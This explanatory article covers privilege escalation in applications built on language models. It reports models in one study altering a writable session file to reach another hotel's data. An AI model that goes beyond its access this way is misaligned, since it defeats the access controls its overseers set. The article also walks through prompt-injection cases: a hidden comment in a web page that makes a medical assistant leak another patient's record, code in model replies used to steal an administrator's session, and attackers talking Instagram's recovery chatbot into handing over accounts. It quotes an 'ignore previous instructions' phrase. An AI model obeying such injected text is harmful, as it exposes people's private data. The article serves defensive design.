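# Privilege escalation in applications built on language models: what a model may do compared with anonymous and logged-in users

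## Accounts, permissions and what a connected model can do

In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining access, or carrying out actions, beyond what a system has granted. For most of its history, the term referred to flaws in operating systems and websites, such as one that let a bank customer open another customer's account by altering a web address. It now matters for language models, the programs that generate text in products such as ChatGPT, because companies connect them to customer records, mailboxes, databases and browsers. A person using such a product may get back a record that the same company's website would have refused to show. Whether that can happen depends largely on whose permissions the product's developers choose to give the connected model.

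### One website, three people

In an online shop, an anonymous user (someone who has not logged in) can browse the catalogue and fill a basket. A customer with an account can also see her past orders and change her delivery address. An administrator can set prices, issue refunds and open any customer's record.

Authentication means establishing who someone is. The customer types her email address and password, and the server compares them with what it has on file. If they match, the server opens a session. It records that this browser belongs to, say, customer 512, and gives the browser a long random string (a cookie) to send back with every later request. The identity in that record is the session identity, and it stays 512 whatever name the customer types into a form on the site.

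Authorization means deciding what an identified or anonymous party may do, and it has to happen at every request. When customer 512 asks for order 4417, the shop's code looks up who placed that order and refuses the request if it wasn't the customer identified by the session. Authorization can fail even when authentication works, as when a site correctly identifies a customer but doesn't check that the order is hers.

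The shop's software also has to log in to the database that stores the orders. Shops do not usually create a database account for each customer. Instead, the web application connects with one service account, which belongs to the software and can read everybody's orders. A few lines of code between the request and the database protect the customers, and anyone who can reach the database by a route that bypasses that code can read every order.

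A connected model can easily become a route to data that a user is not permitted to see. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, describes a typical layout in which a server holds protected data behind an internal interface that both the ordinary user-facing interface and a language model can call. The user-facing interface blocks requests for other people's data. If nothing blocks the same requests from the model, an attacker can try to induce the model to make them.

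### From a typed request to a tool call

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To let it do more, a developer offers it tools, which are functions or services such as an order lookup or a password reset. In the shop's chat assistant the sequence runs like this:

1. The customer types "Has order 4417 shipped?" Her browser sends the sentence to the shop's server, along with her session cookie.
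2. The application's code assembles the model's input: the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the new message.
3. The model generates text. If the request needs a lookup, that text is a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments: get_order, with order number 4417.
4. The application's code reads the tool call, finds the matching function and runs it. The function connects to the database under some account.
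5. The result goes back into the model's input as more text, and the model writes either another tool call or a reply to the customer.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) writes the third step as the formula a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_t−1, M_t). At step t, the model f samples an action a, given the user's prompt p, the trajectory Tr of earlier actions and their results, and whatever the system keeps in memory M. None of these inputs has to include a credential. The shop's cookie was used in the first step and is not part of the model's input. The application can add a sentence to the input saying that the current user is customer 512, but that sentence is one among many, and the model may still write a different number into a tool call.

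The model only writes text. It can write a request for order 4418, or for a tool that does not exist, but nothing happens until the application's code acts on it. The designer decides what authority the request gets at the fourth step. One shop's function might connect with the service account and fetch whatever order number the tool call contains, while another's first checks that the order's owner matches the session identity. The same model output could then show a customer a stranger's order in the first shop but not in the second.

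### Four grants

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes agents, meaning models that work through a task over a series of tool calls, as acting directly on a user's behalf. This description specifies whom the agent works for but not whose permission it acts with. A designer has four options for that permission.

The most cautious option is to give the model the same access as an anonymous visitor. The shop's assistant can then answer questions about the catalogue, delivery charges and the returns policy, and anyone who tricks it into misusing its tools gets only pages that the public can already read. Designers choose this option for assistants that strangers can use. A shop can keep to it even when the person typing has logged in, but with this access the assistant cannot tell customers where their parcels are.

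Giving the model the logged-in user's access removes that limit. The assistant can then do anything customer 512 could do by clicking, and nothing more. Carrying out a tool call with the user's permissions instead of the application's own is called acting in the user's context. This is appealing partly because the shop can reuse the rules it has already written about what customers may do. But although the customer only asked about a parcel, the assistant could also change her address or close her account.

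A designer can grant the model only the part of the user's access that the task needs. For example, the model might be allowed to read the customer's orders, perhaps for the length of one conversation, but not to change anything. A mistaken or manipulated tool call can then do less damage. This takes more effort than the other options because someone has to work out beforehand what each task requires, and the systems behind the tools have to support permissions that narrow. One way to grant this access is with tokens that carry both the user's identity and the narrower permission.

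Finally, the model can have more access than the user. Often this is for convenience, because a developer short of time can use a service account that already exists and works for every customer. Sometimes the job requires it. A customer may not be allowed to read the warehouse's inventory table, but she can reasonably ask whether a kettle is in stock. The analysis by nccdavid gives the example of a model that compares financial records and so can read several users' data at a time. Account recovery is harder still, because a person who has lost a password cannot log in to ask for a new one, so a tool like Instagram's recovery assistant needs power over accounts whose owners the system cannot yet recognize. In cases like these, the designer cannot limit the model to less access than the user has, but can put a narrow function between the user and the extra authority, such as one that answers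 yes or no about the kettle without exposing the table.

### Hardy's compiler

The danger in that last kind of grant got its name from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. In it, Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used, so the staff had the compiler write them to (SYSX)STAT. They gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license for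 SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had worked as written, and nobody had stolen a password. Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output in it. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to review the list of refused files whenever a file was added. The code that wrote the output was correct until the staff granted the license, and to notice the change, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

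He concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the license, and could not state which one it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request, and the request leads it to use that authority for them.

The confusion arises from what security researchers call ambient authority. A program relies on ambient authority when it need only name an object and an operation, and the system grants or refuses permission based on which program made the request, or whose program it is. Ordinary programs on Windows and Unix open files this way, with the permission coming from the account under which the program runs rather than from the file name. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name (SYSX)BILL, the compiler supplied the permission, and nothing linked the two. A get_order function that runs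 on the shop's service account has the same structure, since the order number comes from the customer through the model while the permission comes from the shop. If anything, the model makes the problem worse, because it composes the whole tool call from everything in its input, whereas Tymshare's compiler copied the name that the user typed.

The first fix was a new system call that let the compiler declare, for each file, whether it was using its own authority or the user's. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. This is very close to what developers of language-model applications now mean by acting in the user's context. Hardy was not satisfied with it, because some applications soon needed more than two authorities and things other than files also needed protection. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object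 and authorize its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Applying it limits the damage a confused deputy can do but does not remove the confusion. The compiler needed access to only one file, but the staff gave it access to a whole directory. Narrower access would have protected the billing information, but a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics, which Hardy notes also need protecting.

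The principle is also hard to apply. To find the minimum set of permissions, a designer must know in advance what the program will do, so in practice people remove the permissions that look unnecessary and keep the rest. An assistant's actions are even harder to predict when it accepts any request in ordinary language.

### Horizontal and vertical escalation

If customer 512 gets the shop's assistant to show her customer 513's orders, the escalation is horizontal, because she sees another customer's data while her role stays the same. If she gets the assistant to issue her a refund, which only administrators may do, the escalation is vertical. An anonymous visitor who obtains a customer's order history has arguably escalated both vertically and horizontally, by gaining a customer's role and a particular person's records.

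Vertical and horizontal escalation require different checks. A rule that only administrators may use the refund tool prevents the vertical case. Rules about roles can't prevent the horizontal case, because customers 512 and 513 have the same role and both may look up orders. Preventing it requires comparing the record's owner with the session identity. If a designer removes every administrative tool from the model but leaves the order lookup running on the service account, horizontal escalation is still possible.

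### A formal condition

Siu and colleagues give the confused deputy a precise definition. They represent permissions as a graph G = (S, R). The set S contains everything that can supply information, which includes users, files, databases, tools and the agent itself. The set R contains pairs, and a pair (a, b) belongs to R when a has permission to access or influence b. User A's pair with calendar A is in R, for example, and user A's pair with calendar B is not. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an action for an authenticated user accesses a target and

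(user, target) ∉ R while (agent, target) ∈ R.

The user lacks permission, the agent has it, and the agent uses it for the user.

Their example is an employee who has logged in and types "show me all employee salaries". Her pair with the human-resources database is not in R, but the agent's pair is, because the agent also performs administrative tasks. If the model writes the query and the application's code runs it under the agent's account, the database checks the agent's permissions and returns the salaries, which the agent passes on to an employee who is not allowed to see them. The attack requires both halves of the condition. If a payroll manager with access to the database asks the same question, the query is ordinary work, and if the agent has no permission for the database, the query fails whoever asks. Running the query with the employee's own permissions also prevents this attack,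 because the database then refuses her as it would if she queried it directly.

The employee in the example asked plainly, without trickery, and the model complied, so training a model to follow instructions more faithfully would not protect the salaries.

Read literally, the condition would also flag the shop's stock check, and Tymshare's compiler every time it updated the statistics file, which its users had no right to write. These cases differ from the salary query because the program uses its extra authority for a purpose its owner set, and the user cannot steer it toward a target of her choosing. A designer can express this by treating the stock check as a separate resource that customers have permission to use, while the inventory table behind it stays closed to them. The definition also refers to an authenticated user, and the framework counts logged-out users as unauthenticated sources,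 along with web pages and outside files. An anonymous visitor who asks for the salaries therefore falls outside the definition's wording, but it is easy to add the visitor to the graph with permission for public pages only and apply the same test.

The attack fits Siu and colleagues' rule on data isolation better than the category they give it, a failure of source authorization. They define source authorization as a check that instructions come from an authenticated source, and the employee is authenticated. The data isolation rule tests each flow of information against the permission graph, and here the salaries go from the database to a person with no right to them. The classification matters because a designer who checks only that the user has logged in will let the salary query through.

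The confused-deputy test is useful because it requires little judgment. It needs the session identity, the target and a list of permissions. Any company with a working login system already has the first and probably has the others. Much of the framework, by contrast, depends on oracle functions, which are idealized procedures that determine which input caused an action or whether an action serves the user's purpose. The paper acknowledges that perfect versions of these may not exist.

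### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, text makes a model follow instructions that its operator did not intend. The developer's instructions, the user's message and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text, and nothing reliably separates the instructions from the material the model is meant to work on.

In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instruction. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer who tells a customer-service agent to ignore previous instructions and explain the company's pricing algorithms, which its developer has told it never to reveal. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in content the model reads while working. For example, an agent that summarizes customers' emails might open one containing an instruction to send all customer data to an outside address. Some outside instructions are harmless, such as a recipe's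 direction to bake at 350°F, so the framework counts an instruction as an indirect injection only if its source is unauthenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

What an injection can achieve depends heavily on which identity the tools use. If an assistant acts in a customer's own context and she injects instructions into it, she can extract any secrets the developer unwisely put in its standing instructions, but its tools will fetch only what she could have fetched herself. If the tools use a service account, the same injection may get her anyone's records. In indirect injection, the attacker and the user are different people, and the attacker uses the user's authority. Acting in the user's context does not prevent this, because the user is entitled to read her own mailbox, for example. To limit what the attacker can do, the designer has to grant the assistant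 less than the user's full access.

Because no filter reliably stops injection, nccdavid recommends treating the model as a potential threat actor. This means applying the end user's access controls to the model and protecting internal interfaces as though the public could call them. nccdavid concedes that the safest design, a model with no access to data and no power to change anything, is of limited use and unlikely to last.

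### OWASP on excessive agency

The most widely used guidance on this comes from OWASP, a foundation whose volunteers publish ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. It traces the weakness to tools that can do more than the job needs, accounts with unnecessary permissions, and consequential actions that no human confirms. In one of its examples, which has the same problem as the shop, a tool meant to read the current user's documents connects to the document store with a privileged account that can open everyone's files.

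OWASP gives the example of a personal assistant that summarizes incoming email. The developer has picked a mail tool that can also send messages, and a malicious email induces the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by using a tool that only reads mail, by connecting the assistant through OAuth with read-only permission, or by requiring the user to press "send" on every message. OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. According to OWASP, logging, monitoring and limits on the rate of sending would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

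These remedies are not equally effective against escalation. Requiring the user to press "send" protects a mailbox owner from an outsider, but it would not stop the salary query, because the user making that query wants the data and would approve the request. A read-only tool would not stop it either, because the violation is reading the data. OWASP's advice on identity does help: developers are told to track each user's authorization, so that actions taken for a user run on the systems behind the tools in that user's context and with the minimum privileges necessary. OWASP also tells them to enforce authorization in those systems, rather than rely on the model to decide what it may do, and to check every request against policy, a principle known as complete mediation.

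Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's list in the 2025 edition. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it is third in the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, says that expert judgment and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on this risk. He has a stake in the subject, but the announcement also says that the new edition drew on thousands of incidents.

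The advice to check permissions behind the tools is harder to follow in a shop like the one above, where the whole application shares one database account and customer 512 has none of her own. The shop can pass her identity to the database and have the database apply rules for each customer. Or it can check her permissions in the function that runs the tool call, but then the function has to take her identity from the session and ignore any customer number the model wrote into the call.

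## A medical assistant that lets the model say who the patient is

A developer could easily write that function to accept the number in the tool call instead, without checking the session. In January 2026, Lucas Laise of the security company Quarkslab published a demonstration of this flaw using FailMed AI, a mock patient portal. Patients log in, see some of their medical information on a dashboard, and can ask an assistant to explain a diagnosis or summarize their history. The assistant ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024. Laise included the flaw deliberately and also built a corrected version.

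### A login that stops mattering

The assistant looks up records with a tool called get_patient_medical_history, which takes one argument, patient_id, that the model has to fill in. Laise logs in as John Doe, who is patient 1, and asks for another patient's history, say patient 2's. The server confirms that John's session is valid, then sends his message to the model, which writes a tool call with patient_id set to 2. The function fetches row 2 from the database, and the model passes the contents to John.

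The login worked, but it only determined whether John could use the chat. Once the model wrote its tool call, the system identified the patient only by a number in the model's output. The function had access to the session but didn't read John's identity from it.

Even a careful developer can make this mistake. Who is asking and whose record is requested are separate questions, but they have the same answer in a portal where patients see only their own records. The `patient_id` argument appears to identify whose record to fetch, but because nothing else in the function establishes who is asking, it also ends up being used to identify the requester.

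The database does not provide a second barrier either. FailMed AI keeps its data in SQLite, which stores the whole database in one file and has no user accounts, so the lookup function can read every patient's row. By Siu and colleagues' test, the function is a confused deputy, and the escalation is horizontal.

FailMed AI has the same flaw that lets a bank customer see someone else's account by altering a web address. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the flaw at a clinic, where a patient edits the visit number in a request and gets somebody else's notes. In FailMed AI, the patient can ask for the other record in a sentence, without editing anything, and the model will write the request.

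### Two system prompts

Laise's first system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) described a helpful medical assistant and named the tool, but didn't restrict whose records the model could fetch. When John asked for a history under another patient's number, the assistant printed it.

Laise then added a sentence saying that the model could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. Next he gave the assistant a web page presented as data from a diabetes study. The page's code contained a message to the model that the study required patient 2's full history, in a comment that a browser would not display. The model fetched the history and printed it.

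Unlike in most indirect injections, the user, John, was himself the attacker. He used the document to get his request past a rule that had stopped him when he asked openly. The rule was also weak because neither prompt, as Quarkslab prints them, includes John's patient number, so it limited the model to the logged-in patient without identifying that patient. Adding the number would help with ordinary requests, but text in the file could still override it.

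Laise concludes that the root cause is the tool, not the prompt or the model. His best evidence is a fourth run, in which he went back to the weak prompt, corrected the function, and tried the document again. This time the application denied access to the record.

The word "cause" is debatable, because the leak requires both a model that writes the wrong number and a function that accepts it. A more cautious model might have ignored the hidden comment. Laise remarks in his code that any model could replace Haiku, but he reports results only for Haiku and doesn't say how many times he ran each test. His conclusion is better supported as a claim about how to fix the leak, because correcting the function makes a wrong number harmless, while a better model or prompt only makes one less likely.

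That difference matters because, as Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy*, a run of trials without a failure puts an upper bound on how often a model will fail but cannot show that it never will. If a clinic tries 300 attacks and none succeeds, the failure rate could still be almost 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who can keep trying is likely to succeed eventually.

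FailMed AI is a laboratory application with a planted flaw, so it shows how the mistake works but not how many real products contain it. At least one apparently did. AppSec Labs' *When the AI Builds Your API Call*, a consultant's account from October 2025, describes a document-management system that turned users' questions into internal searches. An injected prompt made the model write a search for documents owned by the administrator, and the user received files that he should not have been able to see. The account doesn't name the product or give any figures. Kroll's *LLM Risks* (2024) reports that 92% of the firm's AI security assessments found a prompt injection weakness, but Kroll sells such assessments, and the figure doesn't show how many of those weaknesses exposed another person's data.

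### Taking the patient from the session

The shortest repair removes the number from the tool's arguments. In pseudocode:

```
# before: the model supplies the patient number
get_history(patient_id):
    return record(patient_id)

# after: the server supplies it
get_history():
    return record(session.user_id)
```

Here session.user_id is John's session identity. The model still decides whether to look up a history, but it can't choose whose. The function returns record 1 whether John asks directly, hides the request in a document or finds wording that nobody has thought of yet.

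Quarkslab also publishes a version that keeps the argument, compares it with the session and refuses the request if the two differ. The protection is the same in John's case, but the model receives the refusal and can explain to John that he may see only his own history. If the argument is removed, a request for patient 2's history returns John's own, and the model might mistakenly present it as patient 2's. Including the patient's name in the returned record makes that less likely.

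The comparison is easier to get wrong, however. In the printed code, the function receives patient_id as text but compares patient_id_int, a variable it never defines. Laise presumably removed a line that converted the text to a number when shortening the code for publication. A larger application also needs the comparison in every tool that handles patient data. Baig and colleagues observe that with n tools and m tables there are on the order of nm places to forget it, and that a query without it returns too much data and no error message. They therefore recommend putting the restriction in a layer below the tools, preferably in the database, so that someone writing a new tool cannot leave it out.

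Developers can hide the user ID argument from the model without rewriting the functions that use it. *How to pass run time values to tools*, a guide in the documentation for LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, warns that letting the model control a user ID may create a security risk. The library lets a developer mark the argument as one the application will supply, then leaves it out of the tool description sent to the model. In the guide's example, a user mentions that he likes cats and parrots, the model writes a call containing only the animals, and the application adds the user ID, 123, before running the function.

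The application must get that value from the session, because a number taken from the user's request is no safer than one from the model. Praetorian's *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter* describes a client's chat assistant whose requests included an account number. The security firm's testers tried every value from 1 to 57, sending the same prompt five times for each. The assistant summarized conversations belonging to many other users, including their names. The client had installed filters against malicious prompts and instructed the model to protect sensitive information. The assistant refused direct requests for conversation history, but it complied when the testers framed the request as an exercise in analysis. The testers, not the model, chose whose data to use by editing a field that the server should have checked against their login.

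### Parents and doctors

The pseudocode above assumes that the person asking is also the patient. But a doctor, or a mother who manages her children's appointments, needs access to more than one record. The session identifies the doctor but not which of her patients she is asking about.

One solution keeps the patient number as an argument and has the function check it against a list of the doctor's patients. The model then cannot reach a stranger's record. It can still reach the record of anybody on the list, whichever patient the doctor had in mind. Baig and colleagues write this as

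Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for all t in E(p).

Here p is the logged-in person, and E(p) is the set of tenants whose data p may see. A tenant is one of the customers whose data share a system. In their study each tenant is a hotel, and in a clinic it would be a patient. Rows(t) is the data belonging to tenant t. The formula combines everything the person may see across all tenants, because a system that checks only permission will let the model select any of it. For John, E(p) has one member, so the formula gives his own record. For a doctor, it gives the records of her whole practice.

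To measure the difference, Baig and colleagues gave models a hotel-reservation tool in two forms. The user had access to three hotels and was working on one. In the first form, the model named the hotel and the server correctly checked the user's access. In the second, the tool took no hotel argument and the session fixed the hotel. The user then asked for another hotel's figures and gave a plausible business reason.

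With the argument present, the models requested the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it every time. All 15 refusals came from versions of GPT-5.6. Without the argument, the server accepted no call for another hotel in 56 trials. Some models still got the data by altering a session file that the test setup had left writable, so the session identity has to be stored where the model cannot change it, such as in a cryptographically signed token.

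The user had access to all three hotels and had asked for the data, so the 26 disclosures were not privilege escalation in the usual sense. The trials measure how far a model can depart from its task while staying within a user's permissions. Such departures could do real harm in a clinic. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to answer one patient's letter, which contains a hidden instruction to include another patient's test results. A check against the doctor's patient list would pass, because she is allowed to read both records.

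For most of a doctor's work, the clinic can take the choice of patient away from the model. The doctor clicks a name in the ordinary interface, the server records that patient as the open one, and the tool reads only that record:

```
get_history():
    patient = session.open_patient
    if patient not in patients_of(session.user_id):
        refuse
    return record(patient)
```

The function checks permission on every call because the doctor may hand a patient over to a colleague while still logged in. The same code would work for a parent, whose right to see a child's record may also end.

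Some doctors will want to switch patients by typing a name into the chat. For this, Baig and colleagues suggest a separate tool that returns only the permitted choices, with the server checking the selection afterwards. The model may still select the wrong patient from the list, so the screen should show whose record is open. Other questions concern many patients at once, such as which of the doctor's diabetic patients have missed a blood test. A developer could write a function for that question that returns only the names and test dates of that doctor's patients. This takes more work than giving the model a general search tool, and some clinics will probably decide it is too much work to do for every question.

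### Counting the records

A hypothetical clinic keeps one record for each of its 10,000 patients. One doctor treats 400 of them, and one mother may see her two children's records as well as her own. An attacker has complete control over the model's tool calls, by injection or otherwise, but the server correctly enforces whatever access the designer has granted. The table shows how many patients' records the attacker can reach, depending on who has logged in.

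| Access the model can use | Patient | Mother of two | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous visitor's | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All of the logged-in user's | 1 | 3 | 400 |
| Part of the user's: the open record only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More than the user's: every record | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

FailMed AI began in the bottom row. Laise's repair moved it to the row for the logged-in user's access by preventing tool calls from requesting data beyond that access. The function's own database connection could still read everything.

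Tying the model to the user's login reduces a patient's exposure from 10,000 records to one. Narrowing the access further doesn't lower that count, though it could limit the assistant to a list of medications or stop it from changing anything. For a doctor, the login check cuts the exposure from 10,000 records to 400, and limiting the model to the open record cuts it to one. A clinic that builds one assistant for everybody and stops at the login check has therefore done nearly all it can to reduce exposure through patients' accounts, but rather little to reduce it through doctors' accounts.

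The anonymous row is safest, but an assistant with that access could not tell John what his own blood tests showed.

### When the page trusts the model's reply

All of this relies on the session belonging to the person it names. In June 2026 Quarkslab published a second report, under the pseudonym Norak, about an application in which an attacker could steal the session itself. The report came from a red-team exercise, in which a company hires testers to attack its systems as a real intruder would. The testers started with a low-privileged account on the client's production system and found a way into an administrator's account. To protect the client, the report demonstrates the flaws in a rebuilt version of FailMed AI. A custom model replaces the original, which was no longer available.

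The attack began with how the application displayed the model's replies. It inserted them into the web page without converting code into plain text, so if a user got the model to include code in a reply, the browser ran it as though the site's developers had written it. This flaw is called insecure output handling, which means passing a model's output to another system without checking it or making it safe. At this stage the testers could attack only themselves, because the reply appeared in their own conversation.

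The application also left its session cookie readable by code in the page, although browsers support a setting that prevents this. Code in a model's reply could therefore copy the session token of whoever was viewing the page and send it elsewhere.

The testers still needed somebody else to view the page. The application had no button for sharing conversations, but each conversation had a predictable web address, and any logged-in user who had the address could open it because the server never checked who owned the conversation. The patient lookup had the same flaw, with patient numbers instead of conversation numbers. An attacker could send the address to an administrator, whose browser would display the reply, run the code and leak the token. With that token, the attacker could take over the whole platform.

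The model in this attack needed no tools and no access to anyone's records. It only wrote text, and the application gave that text the same privileges as the site's own code. Reading the user's identity from the session would not have prevented the attack, because the server would have matched the stolen token to the administrator and given the attacker an administrator's access.

Quarkslab mainly recommends treating the model as untrusted and validating and encoding every reply, so that the browser shows any code as text instead of running it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* likewise recommends that developers treat the model like any other user. Quarkslab also recommends a strict content security policy, which lists the sources from which the browser may run code, and a permission check on conversations.

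The permission check would stop an attacker from luring another patient or most of the staff into the conversation. It might not protect an administrator, who could have a legitimate right to open any conversation, for example to review one that has been flagged. Protecting the cookie would stop the attacker from getting the token, but code running in the administrator's page could still send requests as the administrator while the page was open. Encoding the replies keeps that code from running at all, so it belongs first on the list. The clinic could also have administrators review conversations through an account that can only read them. Someone who stole that session could still read private conversations but could not control the platform.

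The attack depends on several errors in one application and on a victim who opens a link. Quarkslab found that combination at one unnamed client, and its reconstruction cannot show how many others have it. At least one large company made a similar mistake in public. Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, reports that researchers at Cybernews used Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, to capture the session cookies of human support agents. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot*, anyone with an agent's cookie could enter the support system as that agent without knowing an email address, username or password. OWASP ranked improper output handling fifth on its 2025 list of risks and, according to SC Media, tenth on its 2026 list.

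## Instagram's recovery assistant and people who were not logged in

Account recovery is meant to let in people who cannot log in, so a thief can use it to open his own session instead of stealing a cookie to take over someone else's. In spring 2026, attackers used an AI-assisted recovery tool on Instagram, Meta's photo-sharing service, to reset the passwords on other people's accounts without having the owners' passwords or access to their email.

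### Helping someone the system cannot recognize

A patient portal can take the patient's identity from the session, but a woman who has forgotten her Instagram password has no session, so the server treats her as an anonymous user. She may own the account she names or may only have seen its username, which is public. An assistant with an anonymous visitor's access could only explain the recovery steps to her. It could not act in her context either, since she has no permissions until the site establishes who she is. To get her back in, the assistant has to trigger a password change, which an anonymous visitor has no right to make.

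Long before chatbots, websites let strangers trigger a small part of account recovery. Anyone can type a username into a "forgot password" form, and the site sends a reset link to the email address or phone number that the owner registered. The site can't identify who filled in the form, but if it was a stranger, the owner just gets an unwanted message. The site authenticates the person who opens the link, because opening it shows that they control the registered address or number.

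The form doesn't help an owner who has also lost access to the registered address. She may have signed up with a university account that has since closed, or a hijacker may have replaced her contact details with his own. Somebody then has to decide whether the account is hers, and Meta had few people to do it. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2024), hacked users allege that Meta does nothing for people in this position because it cut its support team in the layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023. The Reuters story in Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) also describes the lack of human support as a longstanding problem, and as the reason Meta launched a support chatbot.

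Meta (2026) announced the wide release of that chatbot, the Meta AI support assistant, in March. The company promised to resolve account problems "from start to finish", with replies typically in under five seconds, and listed password resets among the actions the assistant could take or soon would. Most of the announcement concerned people using the apps normally, but Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. One chat window can serve both groups, but the server has a session identity to check against only for people who are logged in.

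The extra power probably helped some owners. Meta told the New York Times that automated agents had raised the number of users recovering hacked accounts in the two countries by 30% in the previous year, 2025 (Isaac and Tan, 2026, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*). That figure mostly describes systems in use before the March release, and the article doesn't give the number of recoveries.

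### From a new address to a new password

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5 to the attorney general of Nebraska, calls the tool High Touch Support. By its account, the takeovers went as follows:

1. A person who claimed to be locked out of an account asked the tool for a password reset link and supplied an email address.
2. The system should have compared that address with the one on file and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug, it did not do so properly.
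3. The system sent the link to the address the person had supplied.
4. The person used the link to set a new password.
5. The person logged in, provided that the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

Journalists describe one more exchange in the middle of the attack. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story on June 1, reports that the attackers asked the chatbot to link a new email address to the target's account. Shrivastava's *Meta fixes Instagram AI support flaw that let hackers take over accounts* recounts TechCrunch's finding that the chatbot then sent a verification code to the new address and offered a password reset once the attacker had typed the code back.

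A code sent to a new email address proves that the person in the chat can read mail there. This is a sensible check against typing errors when a logged-in user changes their address, but it doesn't prove that the person owns the Instagram account. Testing ownership would have required sending a code to the old address.

After the last step, the attacker had a valid session, opened with the correct password, and the server recorded him as the account's owner. Every later permission check would then let him read the owner's messages. The escalation was both vertical, from anonymous to logged-in user, and horizontal, into another person's account.

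Meta wrote that someone with access to such an account could have seen contact details, date of birth, photos and videos, direct messages, activity history, profile information and linked services. The company did not know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at.

Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images, and claimed to have seized short usernames worth more than half a million dollars on the resale market. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that the attackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

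### How many accounts

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. Meta described its count for Nebraska, 37 users, as an upper bound, and SecurityWeek reports the same caution about the total. The Nebraska count includes everyone whose password was reset through the tool, who did not use two-factor authentication and whose account an unauthorized person had probably entered. Some of these people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. News reports wrongly treated the total as a minimum or as the number of people Meta had already notified. The Maine entry gives June 19, two weeks after the letter to Nebraska, as the date for notifying users.

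According to internal documents seen by the New York Times, about 34,000 accounts were affected, of which attackers breached 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The 20,000 fits the official count, but Isaac and Tan do not explain the other 14,000. These may be accounts where an attacker reset the password and was then asked for a second factor, though this is a guess. If so, two-factor authentication stopped roughly two in five attempted takeovers.

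ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats the total as a count of U.S. users only. The Maine entry doesn't limit the total to the United States, and the state figures make that reading doubtful. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the U.S. population, but their 67 users are only 0.3% of the total, which fits a worldwide count better. This evidence is weak because the attackers did not choose accounts at random.

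### Two-factor authentication and the dates

Reports conflict over whether two-factor authentication protected anyone. Meta wrote that an attacker could log in only if the owner had not enabled it. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers also said that the method failed on accounts with a second factor, and they had little reason to invent this. But The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes two-factor authentication as "bypassed entirely", and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* attributes a similar claim to security researchers. The most specific counterexample comes from Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, who said that she lost a second account despite having the protection on, as reported in Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to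 be hacked*.

The letter is the better source here, because Meta has the login records and was writing to a law officer. Wong's account may have been taken over by some other method. But if she was right about the cause, there could have been more takeovers than the official total, because Meta's definition excluded accounts with two-factor authentication.

The Maine entry lists April 17 as the date of the breach and May 31 as the date of its discovery, 44 days later. April 17 is the earliest date with an official source, but Engadget and The Decoder both relay reports that people were discussing the flaw on Telegram, a messaging service, in March. Both may be correct, because people can discuss a flaw before the first break-in that a company finds in its records.

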